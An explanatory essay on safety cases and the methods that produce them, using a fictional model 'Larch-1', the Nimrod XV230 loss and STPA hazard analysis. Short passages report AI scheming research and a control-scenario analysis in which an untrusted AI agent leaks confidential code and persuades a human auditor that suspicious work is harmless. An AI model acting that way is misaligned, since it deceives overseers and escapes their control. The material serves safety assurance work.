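# Safety Cases and the Methods That Produce Them

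## What a safety case is and what a safety case method is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear reactors, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft, usually before a decision such as whether to build the system or put it into service. A regulator or independent reviewer then checks the argument. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have also worked on safety cases for the most advanced AI systems. A safety case method is a procedure for building, reviewing and revising safety cases. A company may use one method for years to write safety cases for many different systems.

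### Origins

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, dates their formal introduction to 1965. According to Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), UK nuclear engineers began using them for reactor design in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers arguments about security and other properties.) An early safety case was a narrative about the design and the reasons for it.

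In many other industries, safety at that time meant following prescriptive rules about how to build things. Rushby traces the move away from such rules to a UK committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing solutions. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and the UK adopted them. Kelly (2003) points out in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that safety standards had existed at Piper Alpha, but the designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety thoroughly. Safety cases also spread to railways, defence and aerospace and, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, to healthcare, high-rise buildings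 and cars with machine-learning components.

The term "safety case" was in use before safety cases included an explicit argument. In the late 1970s, according to Rushby, the UK was considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and the engineers found no good way to fit computer systems into the safety case. They responded by requiring an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals.

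The turning point for AI was 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues described what a safety case might contain for a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. They noted interest from academics such as Clymer and colleagues, from the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Irving at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Irving and his co-authors at the institute, including Buhl and Hilton, wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. The open problems they listed included how to word the main claim.

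### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Suppose a company wants to sell other firms access to its model, Larch-1, through an API (a connection that lets their software send requests to the model). A very short safety case about one danger might read as follows.

- Scope: Larch-1, version 1.0, available to registered firms through the company's API for twelve months.
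- Objective: Within this scope, Larch-1 poses no unacceptable risk of helping people without specialist training to shut down a hospital's computer network.
- Argument, step 1: Such people could not succeed unless Larch-1 found an unknown software flaw for them or wrote working attack code.
- Argument, step 2: Larch-1 can do neither.
- Evidence for step 1: A report in which eight security specialists describe what has stopped untrained attackers so far.
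- Evidence for step 2: Results of 200 attempts at each task, in which Larch-1 never succeeded, even with the best tools and prompts that the testers could devise.

This is an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Putting each part of the argument on its own line makes the weak points easy to find. For example, an untrained attacker might buy attack code from a criminal and ask Larch-1 only how to use it. Step 1 would then be false, and the 200 failed attempts would be weak evidence that the system is safe. Safety engineers call this a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from one to the other.

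The objective, also called the top-level claim, must be about an outcome. Buhl and colleagues' definition rules out objectives about a process, such as "we tested the model with the best available techniques", or a product, such as "the design complies with the standard". In their sketch of a case, the risk is unacceptable if the system's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least one in ten million per year. They offer this figure only as an illustration, but some threshold is unavoidable because, as Kelly remarks, absolute safety is unobtainable.

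Kelly, who had reviewed a number of industrial safety cases, found that authors often neglected the argument. They supplied hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how small failures combine into an accident) and left the reader to guess how these related to the objectives. The author has to show that the system is safe, because reviewers start by assuming it isn't. Rushby classes safety arguments as inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion but don't guarantee it, because no one can test every path through even a moderately large program. He adds that there is no generally accepted way to measure the strength of an inductive argument, so the verdict on a safety case remains a matter of judgement.

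*A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) names four main sources of evidence: the design, the development process, simulated experience from reliability testing, and experience in the field. A new AI model has little or no field experience. In this method, an item of evidence can also be a smaller claim with its own safety case, so a large case becomes a hierarchy. A safety case can also support one claim with two independent arguments, so that the claim still has support if one argument is flawed. For example, Larch-1's company might add, as a second argument, that its staff monitor requests and would cut off anyone preparing an attack.

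A safety case specifies a scope because almost anything is dangerous if used in the wrong way. Kelly illustrates this by inviting readers to try arguing that a house-brick is safe. For a general-purpose model, the scope is usually broad, covering many users doing whatever they like, but it still has limits. If Larch-1's company published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, the six lines above would not cover that release. Buhl and colleagues also include an expiry condition in their sketch. The sketch allows a margin for the improvement expected from a year of better prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once the system improves beyond that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

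### Method, template and case

The six lines are a safety case, though a thin one. A template is the level between the case and the procedure that produced it. It is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a system, and engineers also call it a pattern. The table has one sentence about Larch-1 at each of these three levels.

| Level | What it is | Larch-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A procedure: steps, rules on evidence, review and revision | Before release, the safety team lists the ways in which Larch-1 could help an attacker, writes a claim about each, tests the claims and passes the result to outside reviewers. |
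| Template | An argument with blanks | MODEL (here Larch-1) cannot do TASK, because it failed in all of NUMBER attempts under CONDITIONS. |
| Safety case | The argument for one system | Larch-1, version 1.0, cannot write working attack code, because it failed in all of 200 attempts with the best tools and prompts that the testers could devise. |

Published work exists at each of the upper two levels. Hawkins describes a method for creating cases in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, and *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers a library of templates for AI. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute use "sketch" to mean a best guess at how the argument for one particular system might go. A sketch is therefore a rough draft of a safety case, not a template.

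Bishop and Bloomfield discuss structure and process separately in one paper. The first half covers claims, arguments and evidence, and the paper then turns to the process for producing a case, from the first list of safety functions to long-term monitoring. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure for its equipment projects, is an official example of a method. It covers who oversees the documents, the minimum evidence a case needs, who reviews and signs, and when to review again. It also has a heading for when the work leads to the conclusion that the system is not safe enough, so a team can follow a method fully and still finish without a case for going ahead.

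Some of the confusion comes from the word "method", which is used in two senses. Rushby opens his report by calling assurance cases a method for providing assurance, and researchers at the AI Security Institute likewise propose safety cases as a method for carrying out a company's safety policy. In that usage, the method is the general practice of arguing for safety, as opposed to, say, following a checklist. Here, "safety case method" has the narrower meaning of a particular way of making that argument, so two companies that both write safety cases may use quite different methods.

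### The case and the report

Defence and nuclear engineers have also long distinguished the safety case from the document that presents it. The UK defence standard that ASEMS quotes defines the safety case as an argument with its body of evidence. Under the same standard, a safety case report summarises the argument and evidence and records progress against the safety programme. The case grows from the first concept of a project until the equipment is in service, and its evidence need not all be kept in one place. The report describes the case as it stands at one date, usually because somebody has to approve a step such as user trials.

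If Larch-1's company issues a report in March and a tester gets the model to write working attack code in June, the company no longer has a sound safety case, even though the report hasn't changed. A report can also lack a compelling argument from the start. Kelly lists the headings of a typical report, from scope and system description through risk assessment to conclusions, and observes that an organisation can have a document called the Safety Case, with every heading in place, and still have no safety case because the document contains no such argument.

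People confuse a safety case with its report partly because they sign, send and file documents, and an argument reaches a regulator only inside one. Some definitions also blur the distinction. Bishop and Bloomfield call a safety case a documented body of evidence. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) uses the term for all the documentation and also for any subset of it that a company submits. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, describes safety cases as reports in the abstract and as structured arguments in the summary that follows. The confusion is common enough that *MASSC Issue 3*, a UK manual on safety cases for military air systems, includes guidance on telling case and report apart.

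Habli and Kelly (2007), in *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases*, distinguish the reasoning from the diagram that depicts it and the report that contains the diagram. They conclude that only the reasoning is the safety case.

### Two notations

Most such diagrams follow one of two conventions. One is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came from the University of York in the 1990s, largely from Kelly's doctoral thesis. A GSN diagram starts with the top-level claim, called a "goal", and breaks it into smaller goals until each can be supported directly by an item of evidence, called a "solution". A "strategy" between a goal and its sub-goals explains the reasoning behind the split, and other symbols show context, assumptions and justifications. In Kelly's example, the top goal is that the control logic of an industrial press is free of faults. One strategy is to address each safety requirement,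 and another is to address each known software hazard. The second strategy leads to the goal that the press can close unexpectedly, past the point of no return, only if a component fails. A fault tree and a set of test results support that goal. Rushby objects that GSN allows authors to omit the strategy where they find the split obvious, since different readers may then supply different reasons.

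Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, comes from Adelard, the London firm where Bishop and Bloomfield worked. Its diagrams look much like GSN's but use different shapes and reverse the arrows. Rushby sees a larger difference in emphasis, with CAE users focusing more on justifying each step, sometimes at length, and GSN users more on the overall structure. CAE also provides "building blocks" for single steps. An author uses a decomposition block to split a claim into parts, for instance that an aircraft system is safe on the ground, in the air and in transition between them, and must then also defend the assumption that no other situation exists. A concretion block replaces a vague claim with a precise one, much as "Larch-1 is safe" became a claim about untrained attackers and hospital networks.

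A notation is neither a method nor a safety case. Larch-1's team could draw its six lines in correct GSN, including the doubtful first step, and would still have to decide how many tests to run and who should review the result. Rushby does call CAE and GSN methodologies, and the building blocks do give guidance, but mostly on how to compose the argument. Habli and Kelly warn that a tidy diagram can make a weak case look strong, and Kelly regards clear presentation as only part of the answer. Notations are well established, yet *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* describes the standard of practice across industries as still mixed.

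### Safety frameworks

AI companies had begun to publish safety frameworks before safety cases reached the industry. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks from all its frontier models. It typically names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, explains how the company will measure them and outlines the safeguards that a model above a threshold needs. A safety case, by contrast, concerns one model in one setting. Buhl and colleagues counted four published frameworks in 2024, with 16 companies committed to publishing one. Researchers at the AI Security Institute later counted more than 11 published frameworks.

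A framework can supply much of the material for a case. Suppose the framework of Larch-1's company forbids releasing a model without extra safeguards if it writes working attack code in more than one attempt in a hundred. Larch-1 failed in all 200 attempts, so on those tests the company has kept to its rule. Buhl and colleagues do not accept this as a safety case unless the developer also justifies the rule, by explaining why a model that meets it is safe enough to release in the chosen way. That may be hard. The rule permits a success rate of exactly one in a hundred, and at that rate a user who makes 500 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

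Safety cases may also change what a company can sensibly put in its framework. Precise commitments may turn out to be wrong for future models whose safeguards nobody has designed yet. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a framework can then set a broader condition, for instance that safeguards must be sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, and that the company can show in each model's safety case that the condition is met.

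## What the finished document shows and what depends on how it was made

An outside reviewer of Larch-1's safety case receives the six lines, the specialists' report and the test results. The reviewer was probably not present when the safety team chose the tests or argued over the wording. A careful reader can find some of the document's faults, but others aren't visible in it, and the reader can judge how likely those are only by finding out how the company did the work.

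### What a reader can check

A reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the claims beneath it. Larch-1's first step holds that untrained attackers could not succeed without an unknown flaw or working attack code. If the team had written that they *usually* need one of the two, the conclusion would no longer follow, because some attackers might need neither. A reader can test this reasoning without knowing whether the premises are true, and Rushby calls this separation of reasoning from subject matter the hallmark of logic. Although safety arguments are inductive, he wants the people who write them to adapt classical logic rather than abandon it.

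A reader can also check whether the evidence bears on the claims. If the testers had given Larch-1 exercises from a programming course, or had tested an earlier version, the reader could tell from the test report that the results had little to do with version 1.0's ability to attack a hospital. The reader can also compare the scope with the intended use, and would notice a mismatch if the company planned to open Larch-1 to the general public.

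### What a reader cannot see

A safety case covers the hazards, or potential sources of harm, that somebody thought of. Rushby describes assurance as using finite resources to explore two potentially infinite spaces: the circumstances a system will meet and the things that could go wrong. A reader can see what was explored, but can't easily tell what was left out. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, repeats Kelly's warning about diagrams with a box that reads "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to a hazard log. Kelly complains that the real argument about mitigation is often less tidy than the box. The word "identified" is also a problem, because a team that identifies very few hazards will find the claim easy to satisfy. Two engineers who list the dangers of Larch-1 in an afternoon could produce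 twelve entries, and so could a larger team that spends a month on the list with people who run hospital networks.

The finished document also doesn't show which tests were left out. Suppose that Larch-1 can write working attack code, but succeeds only once in 200 attempts on average. It would still have about a 37% chance of failing 200 independent attempts in a row. If the team ran five such sets with slightly different prompts, the chance that at least one set contained no success would be about 90%. The team could report that set and leave out the other four, and the reader would see the same 200 failures as before.

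The document's history can disappear in a similar way. An earlier reviewer may have rejected the case because attackers can buy code from criminals. If the company then rewords step 1 and sends the case to somebody else, the new reviewer can't learn about the objection from the text.

A company can disclose much of how it produced its safety case. It can attach a log of every test run, a list of the hazards it considered and dismissed, and the comments of earlier reviewers. These records help, but a reader can't tell from the log alone whether it is complete. Confirming that requires someone who watched the tests or has access to the computers on which the team ran them.

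### Good and bad methods, good and bad cases

Here, a safety case is good if its argument and evidence justify its top-level claim. A method is good if it usually produces good cases and usually stops bad ones before approval. Either can be good without the other, as the table illustrates with Larch-1.

| | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Good method | The team consults specialists, reports every test run and has outsiders review the case. The argument is sound. | The team does all of this, but nobody involved knows that criminals sell ready-made attack code, so step 1 is false. |
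| Bad method | One engineer writes the case in an afternoon and nobody reviews it. She happens to know the subject well, and the argument is sound. | The same engineer copies the case for an older model and changes the name. The new model can write attack code. |

To refute the engineer's argument, a reader must find something wrong with a claim, an item of evidence or a step between them. Discovering that she worked alone for an afternoon doesn't refute it, but does matter for whatever the reader can't check, such as whether she considered other dangers. It also matters for the future, because the company has little reason to expect its case for Larch-2 to be as good.

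A good method also cannot make up for a visible flaw in the case. Once a reviewer has noticed that attackers can buy code, the number of specialists the team consulted makes no difference to step 1.

A safe system can have a bad safety case. Larch-1 might be harmless even though the argument for it has many flaws, and a regulator who rejects the argument may be turning down a safe product. People who rely on an approval, such as the hospital, care mainly about the system, so the value of the approval to them depends on how often the process approves safe systems and how often it approves unsafe ones.

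### How much an acceptance is worth

Suppose that companies submit many systems for approval, and that a share p of these systems meet their top-level claims. Call these systems good and the rest bad. The process accepts a good system with probability a and a bad one with probability b. Of all the systems, a share pa are good and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b are bad and accepted. The probability that an accepted system is good is therefore

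P(good | accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The table applies the formula to 1,000 systems, of which 800 are good, so p = 0.8. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Process | a | b | Good systems accepted | Bad systems accepted | P(good given acceptance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict review | 0.95 | 0.05 | 760 | 10 | about 0.99 |
| Lenient review | 0.95 | 0.6 | 760 | 120 | about 0.86 |
| Strict review, up to five submissions | almost 1 | 0.23 | 800 | 45 | about 0.95 |
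| Everything accepted | 1 | 1 | 800 | 200 | 0.80 |

An accepted safety case could read exactly the same in all four rows. The rows differ because of a and b, which are properties of the process and don't appear in the document. Before the review, the odds that a system is good are 4 to 1, and an acceptance multiplies these odds by a/b. The multiplier is 19 under strict review, about 1.6 under lenient review, and 1 if the reviewers accept everything, in which case people learn nothing from an acceptance about whether the system is good.

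The third row covers companies that may resubmit a rejected case without changing the system, up to five submissions in all. Each time, new reviewers have a 5% chance of accepting a bad system. The chance that all five sets of reviewers reject it is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 0.77, so b rises from 0.05 to about 0.23. Good systems are also accepted more often, since almost none are rejected five times in a row, but the share of bad systems among the accepted ones still rises from about 1% to about 5%.

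This calculation assumes that the reviews are independent, meaning that a mistake by one set of reviewers doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the next. Real reviews may well not be independent. If the reviewers share training and blind spots, later reviewers will mostly repeat the first verdict, and b will stay closer to 0.05. A company may also learn from each rejection which wording gets through. Later reviewers are then more likely to err than the first, and b could exceed 0.23. If the company responds to a rejection by repairing the system, the calculation no longer applies, because a bad system may have become a good one.

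The result also depends on p, which may be low for an unfamiliar kind of system. If only 200 of the 1,000 systems were good, strict review with a single submission would give a probability of about 0.83, lower than the 0.86 from lenient review when 800 are good. After accepting a case, a strict reviewer of a novel AI model may therefore have less reason for confidence than a lenient reviewer of routine equipment.

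### Process as evidence

Engineers disagree about whether the quality of a development process can itself be evidence that a system is safe. The question arose with software because testing alone can't establish the failure rates that regulators want. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) reports that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate a rate between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10,000. For civil aircraft software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, the target is one failure in a billion flying hours. It cites an estimate by Butler and Finelli that a test to establish that rate would take 114,155 years. Failure rates are easier to establish for hardware, because parts wear out at random and manufacturers have records of how often, whereas software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design.

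Several standards respond by prescribing how to develop the software. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related systems, has four "safety integrity levels". The most demanding level, for a function in continuous use, corresponds to at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Higher levels require a more rigorous development process. DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, lists objectives for this process, and more of them apply when the consequences of failure are more serious. According to Rushby, its successor DO-178C has 71 for the most critical software. A developer who has met the objectives can claim sufficient assurance that the software performs its safety function, but DO-178B explicitly rules out inferring a failure rate from this.

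Habli and colleagues see a "large inductive gap" between the process and the failure rate, because good tools and techniques do not necessarily produce software that fails rarely enough. They quote Redmill, who wrote in 2000 that the choice of processes for each level in IEC 61508 rests on value judgements. They also quote McDermid's 2001 view that the evidence does not support the assumption that processes for the higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. McDermid did not regard his assessment as conclusive.

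Process standards have a good record in aviation. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious aeroplane incident to faulty software, although some incidents stemmed from faulty requirements, which fall outside DO-178C's remit. He also suggests that DO-178C contains an unwritten safety argument, which must have informed the committee that drafted it. He reconstructs the argument behind one section, on reviews of the software's high-level requirements. The claim is that these requirements correctly represent what the whole system needs. Some objectives support the claim directly, by establishing that the developers have left nothing out and added nothing unnecessary. Five others have no obvious place in the argument, but Rushby interprets some of them as ways to increase confidence in the main checks. For example, reviewers can more easily trust a comparison between two sets of requirements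 if the requirements are verifiable.

On this reading, someone who follows the standard relies on an argument without seeing it. That may be acceptable for one more airliner of a familiar type. But Rushby points out that with a new kind of system, it becomes unclear whether the historical record is relevant. A reader also can't check whether the committee's unwritten reasons still hold. Larch-1 is a new kind of system, so if its company reported only that its staff had followed every step of a testing handbook, the hospital would have no reason to believe that the model can't write attack code.

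Habli and colleagues propose to begin with an argument about the product and to keep process evidence for showing that readers can trust the tests and analyses behind it. Their example is a long-range air-to-air missile that must not launch prematurely. Two software components, built in different ways, handle its safety interlocks. If the two are different enough, a fault in one is less likely to cause a launch. Habli and colleagues support the claim about each component with black-box testing, which checks what software does without looking at its code, and with a mathematical analysis of the component's possible states.

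They then attach an argument about the process to each item of evidence. For the tests, the argument addresses whether the testers were qualified and independent of the designers, whether the test cases covered every safety requirement, and whether the team tested the final code on the hardware it would run on. For the mathematical analysis, it addresses whether the analysts were competent and whether their model matched the software in operation. The more the product argument depends on an item of evidence, the more rigorous the process that produced it must be. York researchers also prepared both kinds of assurance for an aircraft's wheel-braking software and found the two approaches complementary.

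The UK's nuclear rules also combine the two approaches. According to *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, nuclear site operators must produce safety cases under licence conditions that set goals without prescribing how to meet them. For systems whose reliability depends significantly on software, the regulator's assessment principles also contain a clause on compliance with appropriate standards and practices.

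The York proposal fits the problem of dropped tests well. Larch-1's 200 failures are evidence about the product, while proof that the team reported every run would be evidence about the process. The hospital needs both. A complete record of the runs would show only that the team was honest if the failures were missing from it. If the hospital had the failures but no complete record, the team might have run five sets of tests and reported only the clean one.

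### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that escaped fuel had ignited on a hot duct in a lower fuselage compartment that had no fire suppression system.

Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led an independent inquiry. Its terms of reference, listed in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, included the process for compiling safety cases. He published the results as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the aircraft's safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish".

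Three organisations worked on the case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, had both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

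The ministry's team did not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ's staff signed off the work without reading any of them. In the third phase, the ministry's team dealt with the outstanding risks and classed H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. According to Army Technology, the team's leader said the possibility of an explosion in the compartment was graded "improbable". Haddon-Cave adds that the engineers and other personnel at the Nimrod's home base had no part in drawing up the case, and that very few knew it existed.

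The review traces much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. But fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s gave them reason to doubt the assumption, as did the rupture of a duct of the same kind on another Nimrod in November 2004, while work on the case was still under way. In terms of the formula, people assumed that p was close to 1. Reviewers who sign without reading accept good and bad systems alike, so a equals b, and the acceptance gave nobody new reason to believe that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave thinks safety cases of this kind did harm by lulling people into a false sense of security.

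Anyone who had read BAE Systems' reports closely would probably have noticed how many hazards were still open. The third phase was harder to judge from the documents alone. A reader who saw only the entry "Tolerable" for H73 could not tell that the ministry's team had reached that conclusion on what the review calls a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis".

The review concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. This is plausible, even allowing for hindsight, because H73 was already on the list. One crash can't show how common such failures are, but Haddon-Cave also found a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases generally, including excessive length, too little involvement of the people who operate the equipment, and a habit of arguing that a system is safe without asking what might make it unsafe. He notes that witnesses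 had made similar complaints to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Both inquiries followed disasters, so one would expect them to find poor safety cases.

Another shortcoming was that auditors tended to examine the process behind a safety case and neglect its substance. At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, a former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. On the Nimrod project, the ministry's team had a safety management plan but did not follow it, and it never properly appointed the independent safety adviser who should have audited the case. Readers can therefore learn little from a description of a good method unless someone has confirmed that the team used it.

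Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", to make clear that they are about managing risk and should not assume safety. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He proposed that the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house instead of outsourcing them to industry. That change alone would not have saved XV230, because the ministry's own team classed H73 as tolerable.

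## From the system to the claims: the first steps of the method

Somebody on the Nimrod project had at least recorded hazard H73. If nobody lists a hazard, the team makes no claim about it and runs no tests on it, and reviewers have nothing to question. The team identifies or misses hazards in the first steps of a safety case method, which lead from a description of the system to claims that evidence can support. Published methods arrange these steps differently, but most include the following five in some form.

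| Step | Input | Work | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | Design documents, release plans | Decide what belongs to the system, who will use it, where and for how long | Scope |
| Identify hazards | Scope, past incidents, expert knowledge | Look for ways in which the system could contribute to harm | Hazard log (a running list of hazards) |
| Set the acceptable risk | Hazard log, law, company policy | Decide how likely each kind of harm may be | Acceptance criterion |
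| State the top-level claim | Scope, acceptance criterion | Combine them in a statement that could turn out to be false | Top-level claim |
| Divide the claim | Top-level claim, hazard log | Split it until evidence can support each part | Sub-claims |

Teams usually go through the steps more than once. If they can't find evidence for a sub-claim, for example, they may have to narrow the scope or change the design.

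### Describing the system and its setting

The product that Larch-1's company is releasing includes the model, the software that checks whether a firm has registered, and the staff who monitor requests. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call such a collection of models, other software and people a "macrosystem". In their method, the developer first describes the macrosystem and the decision it wants approved, such as giving 1,000 test users access through a chat interface. The developer also states a deployment window, the period for which the approval would hold.

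The description also has to cover the system's surroundings. Bishop and Bloomfield, writing about computer-based control systems, want it to include the equipment connected to the system, how that equipment can fail, and what is likely to change.

Official procedures can be a poor guide to the setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of how intensive care nurses give drugs by infusion. The procedure tells nurses to wait for a written prescription, but in an emergency a doctor may write the prescription after telling the nurse to give the drug. Engineers who relied on the procedure might build an AI system that blocks the drug until somebody enters a prescription, which would delay urgent treatment. Larch-1's scope has a similar weakness. It covers registered firms, but if a firm shares its access key with freelancers, the company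 no longer knows who is using the model.

### Identifying hazards

Before looking for hazards, a team has to decide which harms count. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, such as events that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks whether training a model towards a subtly wrong goal should count as a hazard only when the likely damage reaches billions. The paper also mentions sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which might harm people psychologically without causing a catastrophe. A short list lets a team study each danger in depth, but the conclusion that the system is "safe" then applies only to those dangers.

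AI companies mostly rely on experts to find hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic procedure. Larch-1's company might invite eight security specialists for a day and ask them how an untrained person could attack a hospital. This is quick, and the specialists may know things that nobody has published. But the result depends on who comes, and security specialists will probably think of attackers before accidents.

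Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, is a more structured alternative. Its premise is that accidents happen when people or machines fail to keep a process within safe limits, which can happen even if every component works as designed. Mylius describes four stages.

1. Analysts list the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, decide where the system ends, and identify hazards. STPA has its own definition of a hazard: a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Each hazard, turned round, becomes a constraint. "An attacker has access to Larch-1" becomes "Attackers must not have access to Larch-1".
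2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with arrows for commands and for the feedback that controllers receive. A controller can be a person, a team or a program.
3. For every command, they consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard: the controller doesn't give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.
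4. For each unsafe command or omission, they work out why it might happen. Equipment may break, but a controller may also lack feedback, hold a false belief about the system or face conflicting goals.

One command in Larch-1's system is to suspend an account. The monitoring staff might fail to suspend an attacker, or might suspend a hospital's security team while it is using Larch-1 to repel an attack. They might also act a day too late or lift a suspension too soon. The analysts would then look for causes. For instance, an attacker could spread requests over five accounts, and staff who review one account at a time might see nothing suspicious.

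Mylius tried STPA on a published sketch of a safety case by Korbak and colleagues. In the sketch, an AI company uses an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) for its own research, without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The company fears that the agent will send confidential code to outsiders. Mylius listed six kinds of loss, followed up one of them and one of 18 hazards, and chose four unsafe control actions to examine in detail. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because managers want to finish a project and the security team has no authority to overrule them. In another, a software bug prevents the company from erasing the agent's memory, and nobody checks whether it was erased. In a third, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless.

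Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and that addressing them would strengthen a safety case. The scenarios are plausible, and the one about managers is easy to overlook when testing a model. But no group of experts worked on the same sketch for comparison, so the exercise doesn't show that a workshop would have missed them. Mylius did not analyse a real company's system and accepts that other systematic techniques might produce similar results. The hazards came from an existing list of threats, so the exercise tested how well STPA explains known hazards more than how well it finds new ones.

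Mylius recommends STPA mainly as an addition to companies' existing techniques. He cites a pilot at Google on the reliability of its services as evidence that STPA needn't be expensive. Two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months and found defects. According to Google's account, the same analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if engineers had done it at the start.

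### Setting the acceptable risk

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the usual order of work in safety engineering: eliminate a hazard if possible, otherwise reduce its likelihood or severity, and then have a named person or organisation, the "risk owner", decide whether to accept what remains. The paper gives an example from AI. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training technique could reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Whether that would be reasonable depends on how much harm a scheming model could do, which the percentages don't measure.

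Aviation regulators use a risk matrix with five levels of likelihood and five of severity, and require more severe outcomes to be less likely. Clymer and colleagues recommend the same principle for AI, with outcomes ranging from 10 deaths to the loss of all human power over the future. As an example, they limit the chance of catastrophe to 0.1% during the deployment window. If the window is one year, that is 10,000 times the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration. Both figures are only examples, but the size of the gap shows how little agreement there is on where to set the limit.

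Most AI companies rely instead on the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. According to Habli and colleagues, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose severe risks. One example is a model that would significantly help non-experts develop known biological threats. A company can test for a capability before release, but it has no accident statistics from which to calculate a probability.

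However, a capability is only part of a risk. Habli and colleagues point out that a model can't cause this kind of harm without a person who has hostile intentions and the necessary resources. The risk also depends on how many such people use the model. Larch-1 would get the same test results whether its company sold access to ten firms or ten million people, but misuse would be much more likely with ten million. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* compares capability levels with the safety integrity levels of older industries. Engineers choose an integrity level after a risk assessment, usually under an industry standard, whereas AI developers set capability levels themselves under voluntary commitments.

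British safety regulation instead requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a network shutdown would do £100 million of harm to a hospital, and better monitoring would cut the yearly probability of a shutdown from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The benefit is 0.0005 × £100 million, or £50,000 a year. Larch-1's company would have to buy the monitoring if it cost £40,000 a year, and probably if it cost £60,000, because a cost slightly above the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate, but it could refuse to pay £5 million.

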